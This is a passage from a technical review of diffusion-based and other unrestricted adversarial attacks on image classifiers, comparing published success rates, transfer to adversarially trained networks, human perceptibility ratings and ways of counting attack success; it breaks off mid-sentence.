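The first and last terms serve the same purpose as in AdvDiff's guidance, and s_y sets the strength of the push towards the wrong class ỹ. The middle term pulls the clean estimate x̂₀ towards the photograph with strength s_x. At s_x = 0 the photograph has no influence, and the program generates a new picture. The attack doesn't clip the result, so single pixels can change a great deal. In one ImageNet example, the attack removed a small fish from a photograph of a tiger shark, and the classifier's label changed to another kind of shark.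 The largest change to any pixel value was 188 out of a possible 255.

Kollovieh and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ attacks. A strong version of PGD with ε = 8/255 left them with 68% to 72% accuracy, and ScoreAG left them with 39% to 48%. The network with the highest accuracy under PGD (71.8%) had the lowest under ScoreAG (38.9%), but four networks at one attack setting are too few to establish a trade-off between norm-bounded robustness and resistance to ScoreAG.

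The figures probably overstate how robust the adversarially trained networks are, because the program attacked them with a single fixed setting. Against undefended classifiers, it kept raising s_y until the attack worked.

Some of the successful images may also have stayed inside a norm ball. With the same s_x on an undefended network, the median L2 change was about 0.5, the usual L2 limit on CIFAR-10, but Kollovieh and colleagues give no distances for the robust networks. If an L2-trained network misclassified any image inside the L2 ball, that would be a failure within the stated threat model.

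### Similar damage without a diffusion model

Kollovieh and colleagues also ran several attacks on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images from a 2017 competition. LPA and PPGD optimise the pixels directly but limit a learned perceptual distance instead of a pixel norm.

| Attack | Uses a diffusion model | Accuracy left, WideResNet-50-2 | Accuracy left, RaWideResNet-101-2 | Seconds per picture |
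|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-tuning PGD, ε = 4/255 | No | 46.5% | 59.1% | 1.9 |
| PPGD | No | 5.9% | 18.5% | 0.5 |
| LPA | No | 1.6% | 8.8% | 1.0 |
| DiffAttack (Chen et al.) | Yes | 6.0% | 8.5% | 19 |
| ACA | Yes | 4.6% | 6.5% | 189 |
| ScoreAG | Yes | 2.5% | 4.1% | 79 |

The same networks faced both kinds of attack on the same pictures, so these results are good evidence of a gap between robustness inside and outside the norm ball. They are poor evidence that diffusion causes the gap, because LPA did more damage than any diffusion attack on the WideResNet-50-2, taking about a second per picture. On the other network, all three diffusion attacks did more damage than LPA, though DiffAttack (Chen et al.) did so by only 0.3 points.

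An even simpler attack comes close on ImageNet. GA-PGD runs ordinary PGD but adjusts the norm budget for each picture. On the three networks that AdvDiffuser reduced to under 1% accuracy, GA-PGD left between 1.0% and 5.6%. Enlarging the ball was enough to break them. (On the robust CIFAR-10 networks GA-PGD left 80% to 83%, almost exactly the published scores, so its budget there probably stayed close to the usual limit.)

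A diffusion model might still make the change less visible, but it doesn't guarantee this. On the WideResNet-50-2, AdvDiffuser's images had an LPIPS of 0.05, compared with 0.24 for GA-PGD's. But on undefended classifiers for a small-image version of ImageNet, LPA's changes were about three times as large as ScoreAG's in LPIPS, and DiffAttack's (Chen et al.) were more than seven times as large.

Chen, Gao and colleagues also tried to close the gap by training CIFAR-10 classifiers on AdvDiffuser's images. One of these kept 35.6% accuracy under LPA, while a network trained against L2 attacks fell to 0%. But under an L∞ attack with ε = 8/255, the AdvDiffuser-trained classifier kept only 8.0%, compared with 33.4% for the L2-trained network. It was also less accurate on unattacked images, at 81.8% compared with 90.2%. Each kind of training helped mainly against attacks similar to those used in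 training.

### A diffusion schedule inside a norm ball

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, borrowed the arithmetic of diffusion without using a diffusion model. Their program adds fixed random noise to a photograph and then runs the DDIM steps backwards, using the known noise where a network's prediction would normally go. Left alone, this returns the original photograph exactly. To attack, the program uses the victim's gradient to shift the noise slightly at each of 1,000 steps, and clips each shift. Li and colleagues prove that the finished picture then stays within a chosen L∞ distance of the original, which they set to 8/255 in most experiments. They also derive a simple formula for it:

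x_adv = x + Σ λₜ · δₜ

Here δₜ is the clipped shift at step t, and λₜ is a weight that depends only on the noise schedule. The adversarial picture is therefore the photograph plus a weighted sum of steps guided by the classifier's gradients. This means AdvAD is related to PGD, and nothing in it favours natural-looking pictures.

The attack changes pictures very little. On an undefended ResNet-50, it succeeded on 99.7% of pictures, and the largest change to a pixel value in each picture averaged about 2.5 brightness steps. Against adversarially trained networks, it succeeded on 79.3% of pictures for a ResNet-50, 62.7% for a ConvNeXt-B and 60.2% for a Swin-B.

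These results don't contradict a published score at ε = 4/255, because AdvAD's limit of 8/255 is twice as large. The success rates probably include images that the classifiers got wrong before any attack, since Li and colleagues list a 17.3% success rate for unattacked images in a related test. They didn't include PGD with the same limit in their tests on robust networks, so their comparison can't establish whether the diffusion schedule finds errors that PGD would miss. SSAH, an attack on high-frequency detail, had a higher success rate than AdvAD on the robust ResNet-50, at 84.6%, but a much lower one on the Swin-B.

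AdvAD-X, a more extreme version, skips the attack at any step where the classifier already errs. On an undefended ResNet-50, its largest pixel change averages about half a brightness step, and saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase most of a change that small. Li and colleagues therefore feed unrounded numbers straight into the network, which someone who can only submit image files couldn't do. Even with this advantage, AdvAD-X succeeded on under half of the pictures for the robust ResNet-50 and under a fifth for the robust Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B.

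### Success rates in SCOOTER

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) provides the most careful test of the images themselves. It ran six attacks without a pixel-norm limit and asked people to judge the resulting images. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at ε = 4/255, apparently the same network that AdvDiffuser had reduced to 0.2% accuracy.

Fazlija and colleagues started from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and removed those showing no ImageNet object or more than one. From each class they then took about three pictures that the victim classified correctly with the highest confidence, rejecting any with watermarks, filters or other visible editing. This left 2,966 pictures. The victim classified all of them correctly before the attack, so its existing errors could not be counted as successful attacks.

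Three of the attacks use diffusion. DiffAttack (Chen et al.) and ACA edit a photograph's latent. AdvPP (Zhang et al., 2024) samples from the product of two distributions, one favouring pictures that the victim classifier misclassifies and the other using a diffusion model to favour pictures close in meaning to the original. Chen, Cheng and colleagues list AdvPP among the attacks that need the victim's gradients. The other three attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, cAdv recolours selected regions with a colourisation network, and Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolours each region with colours that are realistic for that kind of scene.

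DiffAttack (Chen et al.) fooled the victim model on 45.2% of the images, ACA on 42.8% and AdvPP on 8.1%. NCF, a colour attack, fooled it on 92.2%, about twice the rate of the best diffusion attack. The other two colour attacks, cAdv and SemAdv, reached only 30.8% and 14.2%, so recolouring isn't generally stronger.

The halved success rates of the two latent attacks in SCOOTER probably come mostly from its choice of pictures, which were the easiest for the victim model to classify, rather than from adversarial training. Li and colleagues ran the attacks with default settings on an undefended ResNet-50 and found success rates of 96.6% for DiffAttack (Chen et al.) and 89.8% for ACA. Kollovieh and colleagues used the same 1,000 competition pictures, and the robust WideResNet-50-2 misclassified 94.0% of them under DiffAttack and 95.4% under ACA. That network kept 85.3% accuracy under a single-pixel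 attack, so errors made before the attack can't explain much of these failure rates.

The rates are also lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve against this network. Fazlija and colleagues ran every attack with its published or default settings, which its developers had mostly tuned on undefended networks. An attacker who failed against a robust network would normally increase the attack's strength and try again, as ScoreAG does against undefended classifiers. AdvPP may have reached only 8.1% because its default guidance is too weak for this network.

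SCOOTER doesn't include a norm-bounded attack on its 2,966 pictures, so its success rates are hard to compare with the victim's published robust accuracy of 34.9% on RobustBench. That score means the victim fails on about 65% of ordinary test pictures under norm-bounded attack, more often than it failed under any diffusion attack in SCOOTER. SCOOTER's high-confidence pictures should be much harder to break inside the norm ball, but nobody has measured how much harder. The comparison by Kollovieh and colleagues is therefore better evidence of the gap, and SCOOTER's main contribution is the human ratings.

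### Whether people notice the changes

Fazlija and colleagues begin with a definition. Take a photograph with exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right, and alter it without a norm limit on the pixels. The altered picture is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. People most often give it the same label as the original.
2. The classifier gives it a different label.
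3. On average, people rate altered pictures as no more than a tolerance Δ away from originals in how modified they look.

An attack can limit its changes in latent space, as ACA does, and still meet the definition. The definition excludes pictures generated from pure noise because they have no original. The rating condition applies to averages over many pictures, so it can rule out an attack but can't determine whether a single picture passes.

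To collect the ratings, Fazlija and colleagues recruited people online and screened them for colour vision, understanding of the task and attention. Each of the 346 people who passed rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 pictures altered by a single attack. The images appeared one at a time in random order, and the scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, because a researcher who claims that people can't tell the pictures apart has to show that any difference in ratings is small. An ordinary significance test can't show this, since a small or noisy study can fail to detect a real difference between two averages. Let d be the average rating of the real photographs minus that of the altered ones. The null hypothesis of the equivalence test is that d lies outside the range from −0.2 to 0.2. An attack passes only if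 the data rule out both d < −0.2 and d > 0.2.

The tolerance of 0.2 comes from variation in the ratings. Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 raters for each colour attack and checked how much the average rating of the real photographs varied between groups. In the most variable case, the average ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, so differences of up to about 0.2 could easily come from the choice of raters.

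No attack passed. The table also gives the Fréchet distance, a close relative of FID for which lower is again better.

| Attack | Uses a diffusion model | Success rate | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Difference d | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Yes | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 1,865 |
| ACA | Yes | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 793 |
| SemAdv | No | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 1,329 |
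| DiffAttack (Chen et al.) | Yes | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 696 |
| cAdv | No | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 548 |
| NCF | No | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 147 |

Failing an equivalence test does not by itself show a difference, but even AdvPP's difference is more than five times the tolerance on a scale four points wide, so raters clearly noticed the changes. DiffAttack (Chen et al.) tended to leave unnaturally smooth textures and garble any writing in the picture. AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed backgrounds.

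The raters were more alert than ordinary viewers because the advert for the study asked how good they were at detecting modified images, the instructions told them what signs to look for, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. The study refutes the claim that these changes are imperceptible, but it doesn't measure how often they would raise suspicion in normal use.

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success doesn't correlate with its imperceptibility, but their figures suggest that the more visible attacks tended to succeed more often. AdvPP was the least noticeable and least successful of the six attacks, and NCF was the most noticeable and most successful. With so few attacks this is tentative, but it fits the ablations of DiffAttack (Chen et al.), where the variants that disturbed the images more also transferred better.

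The automatic scores matched the ratings poorly. The Fréchet distance ranked the six attacks from NCF as best to AdvPP as worst, exactly the reverse of their order by average rating of the altered pictures. A combined ranking over eight automatic scores also put NCF first, with ACA last. Part of the Fréchet reversal may be an artefact of sample size, because the distance tends to be higher for smaller sets, and it was computed on about 2,700 successful pictures for NCF but only 241 for AdvPP.

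Scores for individual pictures don't have this problem, but they did little better. TOPIQ was the most consistent of 15 scores, including LPIPS, that compare each altered picture with its original. Its rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement, reached 0.46 for SemAdv but was near zero for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA. This weakens the case that AdvDiffuser's changes are hard to see, since Chen, Gao and colleagues support it with LPIPS, FID and a similar measure of structure, not human ratings.

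Fazlija and colleagues also gave the rating instructions to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It flagged 89% of the altered pictures from DiffAttack (Chen et al.), but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. The model could serve as a cheap first check for cruder edits, but it would miss most of AdvPP's pictures, which people on average still rated as modified.

### Visible changes and unchanged labels

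A person can see that somebody has altered a picture and still have no doubt about what it shows. In one of SCOOTER's examples, NCF gives a photograph of a lizard a strong, unrealistic red colouring. Nobody would take it for an untouched photograph, but most people would presumably still call it a lizard. (The ImageNet class happens to be "green lizard", so in this case the colour might matter to the label as well.)

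None of the six attacks produces unrestricted adversarial examples as SCOOTER defines them, because all six fail on imperceptibility. Imperceptibility matters when an attacker has to get an image past a person checking for tampering. But a classifier that mislabels an obviously recoloured lizard has still made a mistake, as long as the recolouring hasn't changed the correct label.

SCOOTER's raters judged only how modified each picture looked and never labelled it, so the study doesn't test the label condition in its own definition. Kollovieh and colleagues had 60 people sort CIFAR-10 pictures into the ten classes or "other", and took the majority vote. For 50 photographs altered by ScoreAG, the vote matched the original label 94% of the time, while the classifier was right on 2%. The average L2 change was 0.68, about a third above the usual limit. So at least some attacks can exceed the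 usual L2 limit and fool the classifier while almost always preserving the label.

The result was worse for pictures that ScoreAG generated from noise. The majority vote matched the intended class for 94% of the pictures generated without adversarial steering, but only 70% of those generated with it. Some of this drop occurred because Kollovieh and colleagues kept only the steered pictures that fooled the classifier. This favours pictures in which the generator failed to draw the intended object.

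These votes aren't evidence about other attacks. Each group had only 50 pictures, all tiny, and the attack settings differed from those used on the robust networks. ACA is the most doubtful case. Fazlija and colleagues describe its results as entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object in an abstract form. If people no longer saw the original object in some of these pictures, ACA's 42.8% would include pictures that the classifier hadn't got wrong.

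## Transfer of diffusion-generated images to classifiers the attacker has not seen

In a transfer test, the attacker makes images on a surrogate model without any access to the victim model. Diffusion-generated images transfer well. When Collins and colleagues used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, NatADiff's images fooled an adversarially trained ResNet 65.3% of the time, compared with 4.9% for images from ordinary PGD. But PGD's images rarely fooled the undefended networks either, so its low score doesn't show that the defence stops norm-bounded images.

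### What success and failure can show

A transfer test usually runs as follows.

1. Choose the test photographs. Most of the tests below use the same 1,000 pictures, from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences.
2. Pick a surrogate, and use its gradients to turn each photograph into an adversarial image.
3. Save the finished images, without any feedback from the victims.
4. Show the same images to every victim and record the labels.
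5. Report the attack success rate, which is the share of images that the victim mislabels, or the accuracy left, which is 100% minus that share.

These rates generally include pictures that the victim would have mislabelled anyway, so each needs the victim's error on the unattacked photographs beside it.

A transfer test gives only an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, usually a looser one than a white-box attack gives. If the classifier labels an adversarial picture of a tiger "toilet paper" although people still see a tiger, it has a weakness, regardless of how the attacker found the picture. A correct label shows only that the attack failed with this one picture, which was designed for a different network. The same attack might have worked with another surrogate, more iterations or access to the classifier itself.

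A low success rate on a defended classifier may mean that the defence worked or that the images do not transfer to anything. Testing the same images on an undefended network of similar design helps to distinguish these explanations. If the images often fool the undefended network but rarely fool the defended one, the defence probably helped. If they fool neither, the test provides no evidence about the defence.

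### NatADiff against two adversarially trained networks

Collins and colleagues tested each attack on nine classifiers, two of them adversarially trained. NatADiff and the attack using AdvDiff's guidance generated 2,000 new images from noise per experiment, while the other attacks altered the competition photographs. The rival attacks used their default settings. The figures below are percentage success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

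| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | ResNet-152, undefended | ResNet, adversarially trained | Inception-v3, undefended | Inception, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| PGD | 99.4 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 11.8 | 8.1 |
| AutoAttack | 100 | 10.0 | 3.9 | 13.3 | 8.8 |
| Natural Color Fool | 74.8 | 37.3 | 28.2 | 33.4 | 31.2 |
| AdvDiff's guidance, closest wrong class | 99.9 | 44.3 | 38.7 | 42.5 | 41.1 |
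| DiffAttack (Chen et al.) | 92.5 | 52.5 | 35.3 | 47.1 | 43.3 |
| ACA | 78.8 | 52.7 | 49.8 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 96.9 | 56.5 | 55.3 | 60.1 | 58.9 |
| NatADiff, closest wrong class | 99.3 | 72.1 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

PGD fools its surrogate almost every time, but it raises the error of the undefended ResNet-152 by only 2.3 percentage points, from 2.9% to 5.2%. It adds 1.9 points on the adversarially trained ResNet. On ViT-H, a large undefended transformer, PGD's images cause slightly fewer errors than the untouched photographs (10.5% compared with 10.9%). Collins and colleagues explain that PGD and AutoAttack rely on small regions of adversarial images close to each photograph, and these regions need not be in the same place for two networks.

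AutoAttack's images raised the error rate by 7.1 points on ResNet-152 and by 0.9 points on the adversarially trained ResNet, which is slight evidence that the training helped. The test is weak, however, because about nine in ten of the images failed to fool even the undefended model.

The diffusion attacks transfer well enough to make the comparison informative. NatADiff's untargeted version, which aims for the closest wrong class, loses 6.8 points between the undefended ResNet and the defended one, but only 1.5 points between the two Inception networks. ACA loses 2.9 points on the ResNets and 0.2 on the Inception networks. DiffAttack (Chen et al.) loses much more, 17.2 points on the ResNets. Collins and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gave no meaningful protection against NatADiff, and the figures for these two defended networks support that conclusion.

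The ResNet comparison is inexact because ResNet-152 is deeper than the ResNet-50 that Collins and colleagues name as the defended model in their appendix. The no-attack row also doesn't apply to NatADiff or AdvDiff's guidance, which don't start from those photographs.

Transfer rates also depend on the task. Collins and colleagues repeated the test on Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, with five generated pictures per class. Untargeted NatADiff, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, fooled an undefended ResNet-152 on 37.3% of the pictures, about half its rate on ImageNet. PGD fooled it on 10.3%, compared with an error rate of 8.6% without an attack.

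### The age of the defences

For both adversarially trained networks, Collins and colleagues cite the 2018 report on the competition that also supplied the photographs, by Kurakin and others. Similar networks appear in most transfer papers. Chen and colleagues, who introduced one of the attacks in the table, tested four:

- Adv-Inc-v3, an Inception-v3 that they credit to the same report;
- Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4, two more networks of the Inception-v3 design;
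- IncRes-v2ens, which combines Inception and ResNet components.

The three networks with "ens" in their names come from a 2018 method by Tramèr and others called ensemble adversarial training.

These defences are weak by current standards. Adv-Inc-v3 was trained on adversarial images made in a single gradient step. This training can make that step ineffective without making the network much more robust, which is a form of gradient masking. Ensemble adversarial training makes gradient masking less likely by using other, fixed networks to make some of the training images, but it also relies on single-step attacks. Today's leading defences use training images from multi-step attacks.

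The accuracy of Collins and colleagues' defended ResNet also suggests light adversarial training. It mislabelled 3.0% of the unattacked photographs, compared with 5.3% for the ordinary ResNet-50, whereas Bunzel found that adversarial training on ImageNet lowers accuracy by 8.5 points on average. The networks and test pictures differ, so this is only a hint, but NatADiff's 65.3% success rate against this network can't be assumed to hold against a leading RobustBench model.

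### Stronger attacks on the same networks

A failed transfer is weak evidence that the victim is robust, so a victim's apparent robustness should fall as attacks improve, and it has on these old networks. Much of the improvement in transfer comes from adversary preferences alignment (APA), which Jiang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025). APA first fine-tunes a small set of extra weights so that the diffusion model reliably reproduces a given photograph, then optimises the photograph's latent against a surrogate. One version, APA-SG, uses the same skipped gradient as ACA. The other, APA-GC, computes the full gradient and saves memory by recalculating intermediate results when needed.

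APA is designed to avoid overfitting its surrogate. It mixes the finished image with clean estimates from earlier denoising steps, applies random resizing, padding and brightness changes, and averages the gradients. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, this procedure alone lowered the attack's success rate on the surrogate from 96.8% to 92.1% but raised its average success rate on nine other networks from 48.3% to 62.4%. With all components included, APA-SG reached 75.3% on those networks and APA-GC reached 88.0%, compared with 59.5% for ACA.

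APA-GC achieved this while changing the images less than ACA did, as measured by LPIPS (0.23 compared with 0.37). A version that edits the numerical form of the prompt instead of the latent scored only 0.09 and still reached 62.1%. On FID, however, APA-GC was the worst of the unrestricted attacks that Chen, Cheng and colleagues compared, at 72.0 compared with 64.8 for ACA.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues also used that comparison to test whether querying the victim works better than transfer. They used the competition photographs and eleven undefended victims, including convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-Mixers. For each transfer attack, they used each of the other networks as the surrogate and averaged the victim's accuracy. Their own attack has no surrogate and searches the latent by querying the victim.

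The strongest of their search methods estimates a gradient from queries alone. Let S(x) be the logarithm of the probability that the victim gives to the leading wrong class when the latent is x. The program tries q random directions u₁ to u_q, each with a small step size η, and computes

g = (1/q) · Σₖ [ S(x + η·uₖ) − S(x) ] / η · uₖ

A direction gets a positive weight if it makes the wrong class more likely and a negative weight if it makes it less likely. The program then moves each number in the latent by a fixed step according to the sign of its entry in g. It searches six times, once on the starting latent and once after each of five denoising steps. At 120 queries per search, the total is up to 720 queries per picture.

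The same study ran the attacks on the four adversarially trained networks from 2018, this time with nine surrogates for the transfer attacks. The table gives average accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

| Attack | Queries to the victim | Eleven undefended networks | Four adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 89.4% | 83.2% |
| DiffAttack (Chen et al.) | 0 | 39.4% | 43.9% |
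| ACA | 0 | 38.6% | 35.4% |
| NatADiff | 0 | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| APA-SG | 0 | 28.0% | 26.0% |
| APA-GC | 0 | 17.7% | 16.5% |
| Latent search | 360 | 21.3% | 15.5% |
| Latent search | 720 | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Latent search with guidance towards the runner-up class | about 725 | 6.1% | 5.5% |

An evaluator who used only DiffAttack (Chen et al.) would conclude that the four defended networks keep about 44% accuracy under attack. APA-GC lowers this to 16.5% without any access to the networks, and the guided search lowers it to 5.5%. The networks are the same for all three attacks, so the higher figures reflect the limits of the weaker attacks.

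APA-GC removed 80% of the original accuracy both from networks with adversarial training and from those without it. The latent search removed 88% from the defended networks and 86% from the others. The two groups contain different designs, so these averages can't isolate the effect of adversarial training, but they show no sign that it offered general protection.

The advantage of querying over transfer is smaller than the table suggests, because the transfer figures average over good and bad surrogates, and a surrogate similar to the victim can work very well. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, APA-GC images made on a ResNet-50 fooled a ResNet-152 98.4% of the time, but Swin-B, a transformer, only 63.8% of the time. The advantage also varies with the victim. One search method, which left victims with 12.6% accuracy on average, left Mixer-L with 5.7%, compared with 19.5% for APA-GC, but the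 two methods were nearly equal on Swin-B (21.6% and 21.2%).

An attacker who can see only the victim's final label, not its probabilities, may do better with transfer than by querying the victim. Chen, Cheng and colleagues adapted a label-only attack, which starts from a picture of another class and moves towards the original along the border between the victim's labels. It left ResNet-50 with 37.9% accuracy after 360 queries, whereas APA-GC left 12.8% with none. With more queries the attack became weaker, and accuracy had risen to 45.2% after 7,200. The search had moved the images so close to the border that rounding their pixels to 8-bit values returned many of them to the original label.

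A failed query attack is no better evidence of robustness than a failed transfer, because the search may have been weak. With the same budget of 720 queries, a search that changed one number of the latent at a time left the eleven undefended networks with an average accuracy of 70.8%, nearly six times the accuracy left by the best search.

### Defended and undefended networks of the same design

The clearest test of the old defences compares networks that share a design. Pan and colleagues attacked Mixer-B, an undefended network with neither convolutions nor attention, and tested the resulting images on an ordinary Inception-v3 and on the four defended networks. They do not report the defended networks' error rates without an attack, so those four figures in the first row below come from Chen, Cheng and colleagues, who appear to have used the same resized photographs. DI-FGSM and PI-FGSM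 are norm-bounded attacks related to PGD, with additions that improve transfer. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Inception-v3, undefended | Adv-Inc-v3 | Inc-v3ens3 | Inc-v3ens4 | IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19.5 | 15.6 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 9.7 |
| PI-FGSM | 37.8 | 20.8 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 12.2 |
| DI-FGSM | 38.3 | 31.7 | 34.7 | 31.0 | 20.5 |
| DiffAttack (Chen et al.) | 55.6 | 48.5 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 39.8 |
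| ACA | 58.6 | 60.6 | 63.8 | 62.5 | 56.9 |
| IDATA | 60.6 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 64.6 | 56.5 |

Unlike in the PGD comparison, a norm-bounded attack transfers to the undefended network here. PI-FGSM adds 18.3 points of error on the ordinary Inception-v3, but only four to five points on the three defended networks of the same design. This kind of adversarial training therefore protected against some norm-bounded transfer.

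The defence gave no such protection against IDATA or ACA, which fooled all three defended Inception networks slightly more often than the undefended one. The success rate of DiffAttack (Chen et al.) fell by four to seven points. These results are much better evidence than the contrast between PGD and NatADiff that diffusion-generated images evade the old defences, because here the norm-bounded images did fool the undefended network.

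DI-FGSM, which is norm-bounded, kept most of its effect on Adv-Inc-v3, adding 16.1 points of error compared with 18.8 on the undefended network, so the division isn't purely between norm-bounded and diffusion attacks. IDATA had the highest average on the four networks, 62.8% compared with ACA's 61.0%, but ACA was narrowly ahead on IncRes-v2ens. Pan and colleagues therefore overstate IDATA's lead when they write that it beats the other attacks in every defence setting.

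The advantage of diffusion over PI-FGSM can disappear with a different surrogate. When Pan and colleagues used Mixer-B as the surrogate, Chen and colleagues' DiffAttack fooled the four defended networks 47.5% of the time, compared with 21.0% for PI-FGSM. In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested the same four networks with an ordinary Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The networks' average accuracy was 47.8% under DiffAttack and 48.5% under PI-FGSM. DiffAttack's images were still more natural by FID (lower is better), scoring 62.3 compared with 92.5 for PI-FGSM.

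### Defences that alter the picture first

Chen and colleagues tested their attack on five defences that change the input before classifying it, without using a diffusion model. HGD and NRP use neural networks to remove suspected adversarial noise, and R&P resizes and pads the picture at random. NIPS-r3 is an entry from the 2017 competition. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the picture and returns the most common label.

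Of the eight attacks Chen et al. compared, their DiffAttack was the strongest against the defences HGD, where it left 62.0% accuracy, and R&P, where it left 65.5%. Against NIPS-r3, PI-FGSM was stronger, leaving 57.2% accuracy compared with 70.0% for DiffAttack. Randomised smoothing kept 52.8% accuracy under DiffAttack but only 29.0% under Natural Color Fool, because blurring out fine noise does little against an attack that changes the colour of a whole region.

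In another kind of test, the attacker knows the classifier but not how the defender processes the image first. Collins and colleagues averaged ResNet-50's predictions over cropped, rotated and grey copies of each attacked image. PGD's success rate fell from 99.4% to 14.5%, while untargeted NatADiff's fell only from 99.3% to 96.6%. NatADiff had an advantage because it averages over transformed copies when it makes its images, which prepares them for much the same defence. ACA and DiffAttack (Chen et al.) don't include this step, and their success rates fell by 14.6 and 18.6 percentage points.

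Pan and colleagues attacked Mixer-B and then cleaned the images with NRP, which reduced the success rate of IDATA by 4.9 points and that of PI-FGSM by 42.4 points. But in Chen and colleagues' test on Inception-v3, NRP raised accuracy under PI-FGSM by only 7.7 points. The benefit of cleaning evidently depends on the classifier that receives the images, so the 42.4-point drop doesn't establish that norm-bounded changes such as PI-FGSM's are generally easy to remove.

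Jiang and colleagues averaged results across twelve entries covering several kinds of defence, and APA-GC scored 70.2% and ACA 57.5%. Six of the entries are input-altering defences, which they describe as running in front of Inc-v3ens3. (Three of these six have an error of 1.2% to 3.2% without an attack, compared with 6.8% for Inc-v3ens3 alone, so they may use other networks.) Three more entries are Inc-v3ens3 itself, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens. The average therefore mostly measures how APA performs against defences from around 2018.

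### A more recent adversarially trained victim

ViT-B-CvSt differs from the other entries in Jiang and colleagues' list. It is apparently a vision transformer with a convolutional front end, from a 2023 study of how best to train robust networks on ImageNet. Jiang and colleagues made all the images for this test on an ordinary ViT-B. The table compares success rates, in per cent, on ViT-B-CvSt with those on nine undefended victims and on one of the old defended networks. SAE is the hue-and-saturation attack that Fazlija and colleagues call SemAdv. DiffPGD-MI makes a norm-bounded change and then passes the image through a diffusion model.

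| Attack | Uses a diffusion model | Undefended, average of nine | Undefended, lowest of nine | Inc-v3ens3 | ViT-B-CvSt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 6.6 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| SAE | No | 36.2 | 18.1 | 25.7 | 38.9 |
| Natural Color Fool | No | 35.4 | 19.1 | 27.4 | 35.8 |
| DiffPGD-MI | Yes | 44.1 | 33.8 | 32.1 | 19.7 |
| ACA | Yes | 58.7 | 54.9 | 59.8 | 51.1 |
| APA-SG | Yes | 66.2 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 45.6 |
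| APA-GC | Yes | 74.8 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 42.1 |

APA-GC fooled Inc-v3ens3 about as often as it fooled undefended networks. It succeeded on 72.5% of the images, compared with 74.8% against an ordinary Inception-v3, which has the same design. It fooled ViT-B-CvSt on only 42.1%, far below its lowest rate on any undefended network. ViT-B-CvSt was harder to fool even though it resembles the surrogate, on which APA-GC succeeded 98.4% of the time. All four diffusion attacks did worse on ViT-B-CvSt than on any of the nine undefended networks, so stronger adversarial training seems to protect against them to some extent.

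The two colour attacks had slightly higher success rates on ViT-B-CvSt than their averages on undefended networks. SAE came within about three points of APA-GC on ViT-B-CvSt, but trailed it by almost 47 points on Inc-v3ens3. The large advantage of diffusion over simple colour changes therefore didn't carry over to ViT-B-CvSt, the more recent defence.

ACA transferred less well than either version of APA to the undefended networks and the old defences, but it was the most successful attack on ViT-B-CvSt, at 51.1%. ACA also changes photographs more than APA does, as measured by LPIPS, which may explain its success there. The result comes from one network and one surrogate, and the study included no check of whether people still saw the original objects in ACA's images.

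## Counting transfer successes: clean errors, damaged images and changed labels

The success rates in most transfer tests include every picture that the victim model mislabels, whatever the cause. The victim may have already mislabelled the original photograph, the diffusion model may have damaged the picture, or the picture may no longer show the original object. ACA's 51.1% success rate on ViT-B-CvSt could include all three kinds of error, but only errors on objects that people still recognise are evidence against the defence.

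### Error rate, change rate and flip rate

"Attack success rate" can mean at least three things. Let f(x) be the label the victim model gives a photograph x, y the true label, and x′ the attacked version of x.

- The error rate is the share of all pictures with f(x′) ≠ y.
- The change rate is the share of all pictures with f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- The flip rate covers only the pictures with f(x) = y, and is the share of these with f(x′) ≠ y.

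Suppose a defended model labels 620 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 20 of those 620. The model already got 380 wrong, so it now makes 400 errors, an error rate of 40%. The flip rate is 20/620, or 3.2%. The change rate also counts changes among the other 380. If the attack moves 60 of them from one wrong label to another, the change rate is 80/1,000, or 8%. If it also moves another 10 of the 380 to the correct label, the error rate falls to 39% but the change rate rises to 9%, because the change rate counts a corrected label as a success.

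The error rate is the right figure for bounding robust accuracy, which is at most 60% in the original example. It is a poor measure of the attack, since 38 of the 40 points were there beforehand. The flip rate does measure the attack, but it has a bias of its own. The photographs that a weak classifier gets right tend to be easy ones, so a weak classifier faces an easier test than a strong one. An evaluator can avoid this by using only the clean-correct subset, the photographs that every compared model labels correctly before any attack, though this leaves out the hard photographs altogether. (SCOOTER used only photographs that its single victim had labelled correctly, so its error rates and flip rates are the same.)

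If a paper gives the error rate before the attack, c, and after it, a, the flip rate is at least

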